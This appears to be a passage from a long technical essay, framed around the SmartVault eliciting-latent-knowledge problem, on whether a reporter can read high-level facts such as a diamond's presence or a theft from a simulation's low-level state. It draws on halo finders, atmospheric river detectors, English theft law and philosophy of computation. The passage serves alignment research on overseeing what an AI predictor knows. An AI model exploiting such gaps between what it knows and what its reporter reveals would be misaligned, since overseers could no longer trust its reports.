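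So far the detector has labelled atoms but has not grouped them into individual diamonds. To do that, it can link every pair of labelled atoms closer than some fixed distance, treat each connected group as one object, and ignore groups below a certain size. Cosmologists have grouped particles this way since the 1980s and have compared their results in detail.

### Haloes in simulated universes

A cosmological simulation follows up to billions of particles as gravity pulls them together. Each particle represents matter with often billions of times the mass of the sun. Dark matter, an invisible substance that makes up most of the mass, collects into clumps called haloes, and galaxies form inside them. The simulation stores the particles' positions and velocities but has no variable for a halo. To compare the simulated universe with the real one, cosmologists run a second program, called a halo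 finder, on the output.

*Haloes gone MAD* (Knebe, Knollmann and colleagues, 2011) compared 18 halo-finding programs on identical data. Most halo finders use one of two old methods. "Friends of friends" links all particles closer together than a fixed distance, often a fifth of the average spacing. Spherical overdensity finds peaks in the density and grows a sphere around each one until the density falls below a chosen value. Many finders then remove particles moving fast enough to escape the halo's gravity. Some also use velocity when they first group the particles.

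Everyone at the workshop agreed that a halo should be a gravitationally bound object. They found it harder to agree on a halo's size, because haloes thin out gradually and have no natural edge. So they mostly compared the haloes' positions and the peak speed at which matter would orbit inside them, which depends little on where the edge is drawn.

For some of the tests, Knebe and colleagues built artificial haloes so that they knew the right answer. They placed a small halo of 10,000 particles inside a host of a million, and sometimes a tiny one of 100 particles inside the small one. The finders' lists of particles belonging to the host differed enormously in length. But when a single program took those lists and cut every host off at the same density, the errors in mass were well below 10 per cent, so most of the disagreement about the hosts had come from where each finder put the edge.

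Even with a common edge, the masses of haloes inside haloes varied widely between finders, with errors as large as 50 per cent for the tiny halo. When a small halo fell through the centre of a large one, nearly all the finders failed to detect it there but detected it again on the other side. Most finders needed at least 30 to 40 particles to detect a small halo reliably, though some that used velocities needed only 10 to 20.

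The workshop ended with a blind test, held mainly for fun, in which two equally large haloes occupied exactly the same place while moving in opposite directions. The halo finders that used velocities reported two haloes. Of those that did not, one reported a single object with twice the mass, and the rest found only one of the pair. Particle positions alone could not separate the haloes, much as one frame of Life cannot show whether a pattern has been moving.

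Most of the finders also agreed very well on a large simulation that contained mainly isolated haloes. Later work has concentrated on crowded regions. *Assessing subhalo finders in cosmological hydrodynamical simulations* (Forouhar Moreno, Helly and colleagues, 2025) compared four modern finders on the FLAMINGO simulations, some of which include gas and stars as well as dark matter. Even when mass meant everything inside a sphere of a standard density, the finders' counts of haloes at a given mass differed by about 10 per cent. Near the edge of that sphere, their counts of smaller haloes with plenty of particles differed by up to 20 per cent. When mass meant the matter each finder classed as bound to the object, counts of the heaviest objects could differ by 75 per cent. The disagreement grew towards the centres of large haloes.

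Forouhar Moreno and colleagues found that most of the finders did no better on simulations with finer resolution and did worse when the simulation included gas. One reason is that a cold, dense cloud inside a galaxy can look like a separate bound object.

Forouhar Moreno and colleagues preferred a finder that uses history. It identifies a small halo before it falls into a larger one, while it is still easy to see, and then tracks its particles through later frames. This resembles Steinhart's chains, and it avoids separating the two haloes within a single frame. But it needs frames saved often enough, and early mistakes can grow. The method also assumes that small objects form first and then merge, so it has trouble with dwarf galaxies that form from material torn out of larger ones.

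The amount of computation needed for detection also varies far more than one would expect from the glider example. One finder in the 2011 comparison needed only four to eight processor-hours per billion particles for each frame, but Forouhar Moreno and colleagues report that some finders take about as much computation as the simulation itself.

### Rivers in the atmosphere

The American Meteorological Society defines an atmospheric river as a "long, narrow, and transient corridor of strong horizontal water vapor transport". Atmospheric rivers carry water vapour across oceans and can bring heavy rain and floods when they reach land. A weather or climate model has values for wind, humidity and temperature at each point of a grid, but nothing that marks a point as part of an atmospheric river. To find one, a program needs numerical thresholds for "long", "narrow" and "strong", and researchers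 have published dozens of sets.

Rutz, Shields and colleagues (2019) compared more than 20 of these detectors in *The Atmospheric River Tracking Method Intercomparison Project (ARTMIP)*. All of the detectors used the same reanalysis, a record of past weather made by running a weather model and correcting it with observations. The record covered January 1980 to June 2017 in three-hour intervals. For each interval, each detector marked every grid point in its region as inside or outside an atmospheric river.

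A typical detector looks first at how much water vapour is flowing past. It may require at least 250 kilograms per second across each metre of width, or a level that the flow at that place reaches only 15 per cent of the time. Then it checks the shape, for instance by requiring a length of 2,000 kilometres. Some detectors also require the conditions to last a certain number of hours.

The results differed widely. Along the west coast of North America, the most permissive detector found an atmospheric river over the wettest stretch about 14 per cent of the time. A machine-learning detector with no fixed thresholds had a maximum of about 2 per cent, partly because it often missed rivers that had merged with other storms. Two graduate students who counted by eye for one month found more atmospheric rivers on the coasts than any of the programs did.

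However, the detectors seemed to be finding the same kind of thing. After Rutz and colleagues rescaled each detector's results to run from 0 to 1, most of them agreed closely on how the frequency of atmospheric rivers changed from south to north along the coast. When one of the strictest detectors found a river on the coast of northern California, about 15 of the others found one nearby. The strict detectors were finding roughly a subset of what the lenient ones found. *Consensus and Disagreement in Atmospheric River Detection* (2020) reached a similar conclusion for the whole globe. It traced most of the disagreement to weak features and found that the detectors otherwise agreed remarkably well on the area each river covered.

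In *ARTMIP-Early Start Comparison of Atmospheric River Detection Tools*, Ralph, Wilson and colleagues (2018) compared detectors' counts of the atmospheric rivers that reach Bodega Bay, on the coast of California, in an average year. The counts ranged from 10 to 25, although the detectors used the same reanalysis. Detectors with a much higher threshold for the flow of vapour, which the researchers compared separately, found only one or two. The main group agreed to within 10 per cent on how long the average river lasted and how strong it became. Running one detector on three different reanalyses gave similar results, so the choice of detector mattered more than the choice of data.

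These choices also affect conclusions about the climate. Atmospheric rivers are said to carry nearly 90 per cent of the water vapour that moves towards the poles in the middle latitudes, but any such figure depends on which air is counted as part of a river. *Constraining Atmospheric River Uncertainty Using Instantaneous Poleward Latent Heat Transport* (2025) compared 17 global detectors and found that the heat carried by vapour in atmospheric rivers varied significantly depending on the detector. *Increases in Future AR Count and Size* (O'Brien, Wehner and colleagues, 2022) found that the choice of detector added more uncertainty to projections of how often atmospheric rivers will occur than the choice of climate model did. Most detectors still projected an increase.

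### Choices that the state does not settle

Detectors given the same data can disagree because at least one of them is wrong. A finder that misses a small halo at the centre of a large one is wrong, because Knebe and colleagues put the halo there. A better program can correct such mistakes by using information already in the simulation, such as velocities or earlier frames.

Two detectors can also disagree without either being wrong. If one requires 250 kilograms of vapour per second and the other requires 500, each may perfectly compute its own function of the state, H₁(s) or H₂(s). More detail in s won't show which function is "atmospheric river", because the simulation runs the same way whichever one people choose. People's purposes can favour one over the other. Rutz and colleagues stress that researchers designed each detector to answer particular questions, such as which storms bring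 extreme rain to Portugal and Spain, and that different questions led to different criteria.

It isn't always clear which kind of disagreement we are seeing. The organisers of the atmospheric river comparison wondered whether their programs differed because experts have different ideas of where a river ends. *Detection Uncertainty Matters for Understanding Atmospheric Rivers* (O'Brien, Payne and colleagues, 2020) describes a workshop where more than 15 participants drew the outlines by hand on 660 maps. At the time, nobody knew whether the experts' outlines would differ as much as the programs' did. If they do, a program that copied one expert perfectly would still produce different outlines from the other experts.

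Detectors with quite different rules still agree on isolated haloes and strong atmospheric rivers, and any sensible diamond detector will find a one-carat stone on a pedestal, so the facts are not arbitrary. The choice of definition matters for intermediate cases, and the SmartVault's AI searches through many plans, some of which may lead to such cases. Suppose a plan leaves the diamond on the pedestal as a heap of powder, in grains a thousandth of a millimetre across. More than 99 per cent of the carbon atoms still have all their neighbours in place, so a detector that counts labelled atoms returns almost the same number as before. A detector that looks for a single connected piece of a carat or so returns nothing. The simulation contains the position of every atom in every grain, but the owner still has to choose which detector to use to decide whether the diamond is in the room.

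## Theft, and other facts that depend on people, history and law

Whether a heap of diamond powder still counts as "the diamond" depends on the atoms in the room and on a definition. Theft depends on much more, such as what the person taking the stone believes, who bought it thirty years earlier, and what Parliament has enacted. Two people can therefore make the same movements with the same stone, and only one of them steals it. So anyone who wants to detect a theft in a low-level state must first ask whether that state determines that a theft occurred, and how much of the world it has to include to do so.

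### The elements of theft

Parliament defined theft for England and Wales in the *Theft Act 1968*. Under section 1, a thief is someone who "dishonestly appropriates property belonging to another" and intends to deprive that person of it permanently. Sections 2 to 6 explain the parts of this definition, and the courts have added a good deal to it.

To appropriate something is to assume the rights of its owner. A study guide from Oxford University Press cites a 1983 case, Morris, for the rule that assuming just one of those rights is enough. People usually do this by taking the thing away, but someone who borrows a diamond honestly and later decides to keep it can appropriate it without moving it. An act can be appropriation even if the owner consents to it. The Crown Prosecution Service's *Theft Act Offences*, a guide for prosecutors, gives the example of a taxi driver who was guilty of theft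 for taking far more than the fare from the wallet of a tourist who spoke little English, even though the tourist allowed it.

Property includes money, objects and intangible things such as a bank balance, with some exceptions. For example, people who pick wild mushrooms on somebody else's land don't steal them unless they pick them for sale or another commercial purpose. The same hand movement can therefore be theft or not, depending on the picker's purpose.

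Under the Act, property belongs to anyone who has possession or control of it, or a right of ownership in it, so people can steal from a thief and even steal their own property. In Turner (1971), a man secretly took his own car back from a garage to avoid paying for repairs, and the courts held that he could be guilty of stealing it. The property must also belong to someone else at the time of the appropriation. A driver who fills up with petrol intending not to pay is therefore a thief, but one who fills up intending to pay and only then decides to leave without paying is not, because the petrol is already theirs (Parliament created a separate offence for this in 1978). Both drivers may leave with the same petrol and the same thoughts, so a detector needs a sequence of states, not just the last one.

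To decide whether someone acted dishonestly, courts first establish what the person actually knew or believed, then ask whether the conduct was dishonest by the standards of ordinary decent people. Some beliefs rule out dishonesty, including the belief that one has a legal right to take the thing. In *R v Mohammed Abdi Mahmud* (2024), the Court of Appeal considered the case of a man who had grabbed a phone from somebody at a bus stop. Mahmud said he had sold the other man a phone, had never received the money, and thought this was the same phone. It was a different one. The jury asked whether taking it was dishonest if Mahmud believed it was his, and the appeal judges held that the trial judge should simply have answered no.

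The last element is the intention to deprive the owner permanently. Someone who borrows a season ticket, meaning to return it once most of its value has gone, can satisfy this element. So can someone who takes cash and means to repay the same amount, unless they plan to return the very same notes and coins.

### Two identical rooms

Suppose a woman takes a diamond from a cabinet in her aunt's house, planning to sell it, while her aunt is in another city. She knows her aunt would object. The aunt has no debts, lives alone, and has made a will that leaves everything to the niece and names her sole executor (the person who takes charge of the estate). Room A is the room with the cabinet if the aunt is alive, and room B is the same room if she died a minute ago and nobody in the house knows. The two rooms contain the same atoms in the same arrangement, including those in the niece's brain.

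In room A the niece steals the diamond. In room B she doesn't, because in English law an executor's title to the dead person's property begins at death, so the diamond no longer belongs to anybody else. If a security firm had been guarding it, the firm would have had possession, and she might have been guilty even as the owner. She has probably still committed attempted theft in room B, since the Criminal Attempts Act 1981 bases liability for an attempt on the facts as the person believed them to be. A detector for attempts could therefore correctly return the same answer for both rooms.

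If the atoms in a room are the same in two cases but only one is a theft, a detector that receives only the state of the room must be wrong about one of them. Unlike a real diamond and a picture of one, these cases can't be told apart by any amount of computing on the atoms in the room.

Philosophers describe this with the idea of supervenience. High-level facts supervene on low-level facts if no two cases can differ in their high-level facts without also differing in their low-level facts. Supervenience is local if this holds for individual things or regions, and global if it holds only for whole worlds. Whether a room contains a diamond supervenes on the atoms in the room, give or take the choice of definition. Theft does not. It very plausibly supervenes on the whole physical world and its history, because two worlds whose atoms had always done the same things would have had the same deaths,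 the same wills and the same votes in Parliament. (Somebody who thinks that minds are not physical could deny even this.)

The philosopher Jaegwon Kim used a similar example in *Noncausal Connections* (1974). When Socrates died in prison, Xanthippe immediately became a widow, wherever she was, although nothing had travelled from the prison to her. The aunt's death makes the niece the owner in the same way.

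A predictor that only has to forecast footage needs to include the other city only if something there will affect the picture, for instance if a solicitor is going to phone within the hour. If the forecast covers only the next ten minutes and nobody phones, a simulation without the aunt will predict the footage just as well. Strictly, a person collapsing 300 kilometres away shifts every atom in the room by a tiny amount once light has had time to cross the distance. But ownership doesn't consist in those shifts, and any simulation that rounds its numbers will lose them.

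Ownership also depends on the past. In a closed world of classical atoms, the exact state at one moment determines the past as well as the future, because the laws of motion also work in reverse. In principle, reversing all the velocities would show the aunt buying the diamond thirty years earlier, but in practice tiny errors grow so fast that the reversed run would soon look nothing like what happened. In Life, even the exact present board may not determine the past, since different boards can lead to the same one. A practical detector would need either a saved history or records within the present state, such as receipts and wills, which people can forge or burn.

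Even the niece's thoughts reach outside the room. If she thinks "this is my aunt's diamond", her brain determines most of what she will do next, but which woman she is thinking about depends on whom she has met. Each element of theft therefore draws on several sources:

| Element | What the room can settle | What lies elsewhere or in the past | What depends on a community's rules |
|---|---|---|---|
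| Appropriation | who moved or kept the stone | how that person came to have it | which rights an owner has |
| Property | what kind of object it is | for a mushroom, whether it grew wild | what people can own and steal |
| Belonging to another | who is holding or guarding it | sales, loans, wills and deaths | how ownership passes |
| Dishonesty | most of what the taker believes | whom and what the beliefs are about | the standards of ordinary decent people |
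| Intention to deprive | most of what the taker plans | whom and what the plans are about | which kinds of borrowing count as taking |

### Where the rules come in

In *On Brute Facts*, the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe (1958) asked what it takes to owe a grocer money for potatoes. The customer ordered them, and the grocer delivered them and sent a bill. Anscombe thought that, in the context of our institutions, the debt consists in nothing more than facts like these. The institutions are background rather than a further fact of this kind. Because of them, handing over a sack counts as supplying goods and a piece of paper counts as a bill.

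Anscombe called the delivery of potatoes "brute" relative to the debt. The delivery is itself a high-level fact relative to somebody carrying the potatoes to a house and leaving them there. The same relation links atoms moving to a stone leaving a cabinet, then to a niece taking a diamond, and then to a theft. A simulation supplies the first of these facts, and a physical-pattern detector might identify the second.

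On Anscombe's account, facts at one level never strictly guarantee the fact at the level above. The order, the delivery and the bill might all be part of an amateur film, in which case nobody owes anything. A detector can check for film crews, but nobody can list in advance every circumstance that would make a difference. People manage by assuming that things are normal unless they have reason to think otherwise. That assumption is reasonable for grocers but riskier for the SmartVault, where some of the plans may be very abnormal.

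In *The Ant Trap*, Epstein (2015) separates two questions. The first is which facts make a particular act a theft. These are its grounds: the taking, the beliefs and the ownership. The second is why those are the conditions for theft. Epstein calls the facts that establish the conditions their anchors. For the Theft Act, these would include Parliament's vote and whatever gives Parliament its authority. Epstein also argues that social facts depend on more than people. Facts about a company such as Starbucks depend partly on things such as its equipment, so a simulation of everybody's brain would still leave out some of those facts.

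In *Anchoring as Grounding*, Schaffer (2019) objects that anchors are just more grounds, and that Parliament's vote is part of what makes the act a theft. A programmer building a theft detector would have to make a corresponding choice. Suppose one of the vault's plans ends with Parliament repealing the Theft Act the day before a robber takes the diamond. A detector with the 1968 definition built in would report a theft, but one that works out the current law from the simulated Parliament and courts would not. The diamond's owner would presumably prefer the built-in definition, while a lawyer advising on a prosecution would need the current law.

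### What an ideal reasoner could work out

Now suppose the simulation covers the entire world and its history. Even if the atoms fix who stole what, that doesn't settle whether someone who knew everything about them and could reason without limit could work it out. Philosophers have argued about this for decades, mostly using water as the example.

Chalmers and Jackson (2001), in *Conceptual Analysis and Reductive Explanation*, hold that ordinary facts about the natural world follow *a priori* from a full enough description, meaning that nobody who has the description and the relevant concepts needs to observe anything else. Their description has four parts:

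- P, all the facts and laws of microphysics;
- Q, all the facts about what conscious experiences are like;
- T, a statement that there is nothing in the world beyond what P and Q require;
- I, a "you are here" marker, giving the reasoner's own place and time.

They first argue that P implies the shape, mass, make-up and behaviour of every large object, which is only a change of scale, and that P and Q together also imply how each object looks and feels. They then argue that somebody who knows all this and has the concept of water can tell which things are water. This would fail only if the claim about water could be false while the behaviour, composition and appearance of everything stayed the same, and they can't find a case where that happens.

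They don't think this requires a definition of water. In a famous kind of example, Smith has good reason to believe that Jones owns a Ford, and infers that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona. Jones doesn't own a Ford, but Brown happens to be in Barcelona. Most readers can see at once that Smith's belief is true and reasonable but isn't knowledge, although four decades of attempts had produced no generally accepted definition of knowledge. On this view, having a concept is largely the ability to judge cases when told enough about them.

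Chalmers and Jackson imagine a machine that stores P, calculates the large-scale facts from it, and shows its user any part of the world in virtual reality. The machine is much like an atomic simulation whose reporter is a person who can inspect anything, not just the footage.

Ned Block and Robert Stalnaker had argued the opposite in *Conceptual Analysis, Dualism, and the Explanatory Gap* (1999). They agree that water is physical, but deny that anyone could deduce the facts about water from microphysics using reasoning and concepts alone. One of their examples is a woman who has never learned how water boils, and who is given a complete physical theory and a description of boiling water in terms of particles. She can't conclude that water is boiling, because for all she knows the water around her is made of something else. Chalmers and Jackson reply that she is missing I, the information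 about which part of the description is her own surroundings. Once she has it, she can look up what the stuff in her lakes is made of.

In another example, everything physical is as we think it is, but there is also a non-physical "ghost heat" that has the same effects as the motion of molecules. P would still be true, but heat might not be just molecular motion. Chalmers and Jackson point out that T rules this out.

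Chalmers and Jackson's replies are less decisive against Block and Stalnaker's point about background knowledge. Block and Stalnaker argue that when we judge from an armchair what would count as water in some strange situation, we rely on theories and habits of reasoning absorbed from science, such as a preference for simple explanations. If so, the judgement isn't *a priori*. Chalmers and Jackson answer that experience may have caused us to have our concepts without justifying the judgements we make with them. We can apply the same concepts to an imagined world that isn't simple, and our belief that the world is simple can't justify those judgements, because it is false in that world. They do concede that many concepts are partly indeterminate, and that after a discovery people sometimes have to decide what a word will mean from then on.

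*Blocking the A Priori Passage* argues that the ability Chalmers and Jackson describe needs principles linking the microphysical level to the everyday one, and that they can't account for those principles without making their thesis trivial. According to *Reductive explanation, concepts, and a priori entailment* (2011), their argument relies on a particular view of what it takes to have a concept like "water". Block published a further reply to Jackson in 2019.

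The thesis that Chalmers and Jackson defend in their paper doesn't cover theft, because they restrict it to natural phenomena and exclude psychological, social and evaluative ones. They think their description implies the facts about those too, but they don't argue for it there. A note mentions money as a concept that may depend on what people believe and want.

For somebody building a theft detector, the two sides differ less than they seem to, because neither thinks a list of atoms is enough for a reasoner who lacks the concept of theft. Block and Stalnaker would also require the reasoner to have some knowledge of the world. The statute defines theft about as explicitly as any everyday concept is defined, but applying it still takes judgement. It doesn't fully define dishonesty, and the Crown Prosecution Service describes the intention to deprive as a question of fact for the court or jury,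 with no exhaustive definition.

### Reading an intention

Juries infer intentions and beliefs from what people do and say, without examining their brains. In Mahmud's case, the Court of Appeal gave great weight to the evidence that he had demanded "my phone" before taking it. A detector could do something similar with a simulated room by converting the movement of the air into speech and judging what was said. This won't work if a thief keeps quiet, or shouts "my phone" to create a defence.

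The simulation also contains every atom of the thief's brain, but nobody has a template for an intention to keep a diamond, as they do for a glider. In *Reading hidden intentions in the human brain*, Haynes and colleagues (2007) asked people to decide privately whether to add or subtract two numbers. A program identified the choice from brain scans taken before the numbers appeared, and was right about 70 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The researchers knew that there were only two options, and could tell from each person's later answer which one they had chosen. A plan to sell an aunt's diamond is one of an unlimited number of possible plans, and different brains presumably store it in different arrangements of cells. The simulation records those arrangements without a scanner's blur, but doesn't label which plan each one corresponds to.

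### Running the scene again

A simulation can provide one kind of evidence that no court can obtain. Suppose the niece carries the diamond to the front door, finds the door stuck, and puts the diamond back. A reporter that can run the rules as well as read the state could copy the state from a minute earlier, free the door, and step the copy forward to see whether she would have kept the diamond.

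The state has no variable for the door, so somebody has to decide which atoms to move. The change must also leave everything else alone as far as possible, since a door that swings open by itself would frighten her and spoil the test. Countless arrangements of atoms would leave the door unstuck, and they may lead to different results, so it makes sense to try many of them. If she sells the diamond in 900 runs out of 1,000, that is good evidence that she was planning to sell it.

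It is still only evidence, because what people would do can differ from what they intend. If the niece intends to sell the diamond when she takes it, the theft is complete at that moment, even if in most of the runs she feels guilty and brings it back the next morning.

Rerunning the simulation can also test the wrong thing. Taking something isn't dishonest if the taker believes the owner would have agreed, had the owner known the circumstances. If the niece believed her aunt would have agreed, she has this defence even if her aunt would have been furious. It would be easy to tell the simulated aunt and watch her reaction, but that wouldn't show what the niece believed.

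Reruns also take far more computation than a single scan for a diamond. Following the niece for one more day takes nearly 10²⁰ simulation steps, and a thousand such runs take nearly 10²³.

### Computers inside the simulation

If a thief takes a bank balance instead of a diamond, the detector has to establish what the bank's computer has recorded, and perhaps what its software is designed to do. A theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953 seems to make this impossible. It concerns properties of what a program outputs for its various inputs, such as "for some input, it outputs an order to pay account 7". If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no checker can decide correctly for every program whether it has the property.

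To prove this, suppose such a checker existed for payments to account 7. Take any program X, and write a new program that ignores its own input, runs X without showing its output, and orders the payment if and only if X finishes. By checking the new program, the checker could determine whether X ever finishes, whatever program X is. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do that.

But Rice's theorem concerns arbitrary programs, every possible input and unlimited time, while a simulation runs for a definite number of ticks. To find out whether the bank's computer ordered a payment in the first million ticks, the detector only has to check those ticks. Real computers also have limited memory, so a machine that receives no outside input must eventually stop or repeat an earlier state. In principle one could follow it until it did, but this is impractical because one gigabyte of memory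 has 2 to the power of eight billion possible states. The theorem also doesn't rule out proofs about one particular program. The difficulty remains for questions about what the software would have done. If a programmer has written it to skim a penny from every account on a date after the simulation ends, no theft will appear in the run, and the detector has to analyse the code or run the machine again with a different date.

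Even a complete record of what the machine did has to be interpreted. Consider a circuit whose output voltage is high only when both of its inputs are high. If high stands for 1 and low for 0, the circuit computes "and". If high stands for 0 and low for 1, the same circuit computes "or". Which one it computes depends on the engineers' convention. Likewise, the number in the aunt's account counts as the bank's debt to her only because of banking practice, just as the grocer's piece of paper is a bill only where people send bills.

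### Borderline cases

Some questions about theft would have no clear answer even for someone who knew every atom, every law and every thought. Under section 6 of the *Theft Act 1968*, borrowing counts as an intention to deprive permanently if its length and circumstances make it "equivalent to an outright taking". Someone who means to keep a year's season ticket for a weekend doesn't meet this test, and someone who means to keep it for eleven months and three weeks probably does, but nobody can say exactly how many days the intended borrowing must last to qualify.

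Christiano and colleagues deliberately leave such cases out. They aim for "narrow elicitation", which means getting answers to questions that people already understand and whose right answer would be unambiguous to anyone who knew what was going on. They do this partly because clear failures are more informative than debatable ones when they look for flaws in a training method. They also think that narrow answers may be enough for safety. If it has become unclear whether people are alive and well, something has already gone wrong, wherever the exact boundary lies.

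Anyone who knew about the death and the will could say which room contained a theft, so the two rooms are not borderline in this sense. But Christiano and colleagues also look for signs that the predictor knew the right answer, and one sign is that the fact affects how well it predicts. If the aunt's death makes no difference to the footage, a reporter that gets the theft wrong has not left out anything the predictor needed.

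Their example of a borderline case is an AI that has to put a strawberry on a plate. If it assembles one from scratch, people may disagree about whether the result is really a strawberry. A reporter doesn't have to settle that, but it should be able to explain why the object looks like a strawberry. Normally, the explanation is that somebody picked it from a strawberry plant, which grew from the seed of another. Anyone who doubts that the plant was a real strawberry plant can ask about its parent, and so on back to a plant that was growing before the AI did anything unusual. A manufactured strawberry has no such history, and the reporter can report this without defining "strawberry". Similarly, if somebody swaps a chair for an identical one, or replaces it piece by piece within a minute, it would be wrong to explain its unchanged appearance by saying that it had just been sitting there.

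This is a good way to avoid drawing the boundary of "strawberry", but it requires much more of the detector, which has to recognise picking, growing and seeds in the low-level states, over a history that may go back years. It also depends on reaching a point where the answer is clear, as it is with strawberry plants. The history of an old diamond's ownership may never reach such a point, because it can lead back to a quarrel between two families over an unrecorded gift, and it may have been no clearer then whose diamond it was than it is now.

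## How much of the work is done by the simulation and how much by the reporter

In a deterministic simulation, each state fixes the next. Suppose the state of a simulated town at noon implies that a diamond is in a robber's pack. The rule F and the state at 11.59 then imply it too, as do F and the state at nine, when the robber is still in bed. The same is true all the way back to the starting state, s₀ (along with the vault's planned actions, if F needs them). The state after t ticks is F applied t times to s₀, so any high-level fact about it is also a function of s₀.

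If a simulation knew everything its contents imply, it would know how the robbery ends before it had computed a single tick. If a programmer generated the starting state from a short program and a random seed, even a page of code already implies the ending.

Alan Turing thought that philosophers and mathematicians were especially prone to the mistake of assuming that all the consequences of a fact "spring into the mind simultaneously with it" (quoted in Aaronson, 2011, *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*).

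The standard measures of information make the same assumption. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string, K, is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. To describe a late Life board, it is enough to give the starting board, the number of ticks and Life's rules, so

K(late board) ≤ K(starting board) + K(number of ticks) + a constant

and ten thousand ticks add almost nothing. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, think this misses something important. Their example is AlphaZero, a game-playing program that learned from the rules of each game and a short learning algorithm, without any human games. By the usual measures it learned next to nothing, yet the result was a large network that played better than any person. They trace the problem to an assumption that the observer has unlimited computation. An unlimited observer of Life could just run the rules,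 whereas a limited one has to learn what kinds of object appear and how they behave.

### Comparing two costs

Running the simulation adds computation, and a reporter may be able to use the result. To see how much it gains, compare two quantities:

- cost(H | s), the fewest operations in which any procedure can work out H from the state at the moment in question;
- cost(H | x), the fewest operations in which any procedure can work it out from x, the predictor's inputs (the starting state and the planned actions).

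One way to get H from x is to run the simulation and then apply a detector, so

cost(H | x) ≤ cost of the run + cost(H | s)

If the two sides are nearly equal and cost(H | s) is small, the run did nearly all the work. If cost(H | s) is as large as cost(H | x), the run saved the reporter no work.

Suppose again that we are searching for a glider on a board of a million cells after 10,000 ticks, and that the board is crowded. If there is no shortcut, the run takes 90 billion reads. The faster search takes the reporter 25 million, which is about 0.03 per cent of the work. In Larkin and Simon's terms, the late board is far from computationally equivalent to the early one.

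If the board starts with only one glider, at (4, 10), the glider will be at (504, 510) after 2,000 ticks. Anyone who knows how fast gliders move can work this out from the starting board with one division and two additions, so the simulation saves the reporter no work.

The two cases differ because the amount of computation needed is only meaningful for a family of questions. For a single board, the procedure that takes the least computation prints the right answer, "yes" or "no", without looking at the board. Aaronson meets the same difficulty when asking what somebody knows. "Is 432,150 composite?" is hard as an instance of "is this large number composite?" and easy as an instance of "is this large number ending in 0 composite?". Likewise, a board with a lone glider belongs to an easy family and also to the family of all boards, which is hard. No shortcut can jump far ahead on every board.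 Life patterns can work as computers, so such a shortcut would also jump far ahead in every computation, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved impossible in 1965.

The diamond example is similar. At 1,000 operations per atom per step, simulating one second in the vault takes roughly 10⁴⁵ operations, and sampling the room for the stone takes about 5 × 10¹⁵. But if the vault is locked and nothing happens, we can conclude without the simulation that the stone will still be there a second later. The simulation saves a lot of work only when the plan is too complicated to follow by other means, and those are the plans for which the owner wants a reporter.

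### A message in cipher

Running a simulation can also make a fact harder to recover. Suppose one of the robbers uses a phone to write a message saying where the diamond is. The phone encrypts the message with a 256-bit key and sends it to a computer in the vault. The robbers then erase the unencrypted message and every copy of the key. Let H be the fact that the message mentions a blue van.

There are about 10⁷⁷ possible keys. If the cipher is as strong as its designers intended, a reporter that has only the final state can do little better than try them, which at 1,000 operations each would take 10⁸⁰ operations. A reporter that has only a state from ten minutes earlier can run the simulation until the robber starts typing and read the message off the keyboard. That takes around 10⁴⁸ operations, an absurd number, but smaller by a factor of 10³². (If the simulation keeps every digit and its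 rule is reversible, the reporter can also start from the final state and run it backwards, at about the same price.)

If the robbers forget to erase the key from one phone, a reporter can find it from the final state, even without knowing where it is, by trying every run of 256 bits in the phone's memory. With 10¹² bits of memory this takes about 10¹⁵ operations, less than the search for the diamond. A reporter that has a recording of the entire run can look up the moment when the robber typed the message. So how much work is left for the reporter depends heavily on which states it can read.

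### Rocks, walls and waterfalls

So far we have counted the computation that the reporter does. If we don't count it, it becomes hard to say that a system computes one thing rather than another.

The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued in an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988) that every ordinary object implements every finite automaton, a simple machine that moves between a fixed number of states. Suppose a machine goes through the states A, B, A, B while a rock passes through four physical states, r₁ to r₄, which all differ slightly because the rock's surroundings keep warming and jostling it. If we define A as "r₁ or r₃" and B as "r₂ or r₄", the rock also goes through A, B, A, B, and the laws of physics carry it from each state to the next. By the same method, one could pair a rock's states with those of the simulated vault and claim that the rock had simulated the robbery.

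John Searle argued that the wall behind him was running WordStar, a word processor, because some pattern in the movement of its molecules had the same structure as the program. He concluded that observers assign computation to things, and that it isn't a physical property of anything.

David Chalmers replied in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996) that Putnam's pairing covers only what the rock actually did. To implement a machine, a system must also be one that would have moved to the right next state if it had been in a different state. Chalmers conceded that this condition is too weak on its own, since a rock containing a clock and a dial could satisfy it for any machine without inputs. So he added that where a machine's state consists of many separate values, each value needs its own part of the physical system, and the parts must affect one another as the machine's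 rules specify.

A computer running Life passes this test. Each cell has its own place in memory, and if somebody flips one cell, the program updates the neighbouring cells as the rules require. So running Life is a fact about the computer, but this doesn't settle how much of the work of finding a glider the computer has done.

Aaronson addresses that question with the example of a waterfall that can start in any of n states, each of which physics takes to a different final state. We can pick any rearrangement σ of the numbers 1 to n, including one that encodes good replies to chess positions. If we then label the starting states 1 to n, and label the final state that comes from the i-th one σ(i), the waterfall plays chess.

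Aaronson argues that anyone using a waterfall to play chess would need an efficient program to turn a chess position into a starting state of the waterfall, and another to turn the final state into a move. Those programs would almost certainly be solving the chess problem themselves. Aaronson conjectures that for any chess program that consults the waterfall, there is an equally good one that doesn't and that needs about the same time and memory. If so, the waterfall contributes nothing, no matter who is looking. The argument assumes a reasonable way of writing inputs and outputs. If people wrote whole numbers as lists of their prime factors, factoring would be trivial, but only because whoever wrote the number down had already factored it.

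Complexity theorists face the same issue when they define the hardest problems in P, the class of problems that a computer can solve in a time bounded by a power of the input's length. If a problem counted as hardest whenever an efficient program could solve every other problem in P by consulting an oracle for it, every problem in P would qualify, because the program could ignore the oracle and solve the other problem directly. One usual remedy is to give the program a working memory that grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. Aaronson concludes more generally that calling two computations equivalent is meaningful only if the translation between them uses too little computing power to solve either problem alone.

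A glider detector meets this standard. On a board of a million cells, it needs about 30 bits of memory to store its position on the board, the template it is using and the next cell of that template to check. Predicting Life is one of the hardest problems in P, because people can lay out any logic circuit as a pattern of gliders. A program with so little memory could therefore predict Life in general only if such programs could solve every problem in P, which complexity theorists strongly doubt. When the detector finds a glider on a late board, the run must have contributed something the detector could not.

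### Interpretations that make every answer true

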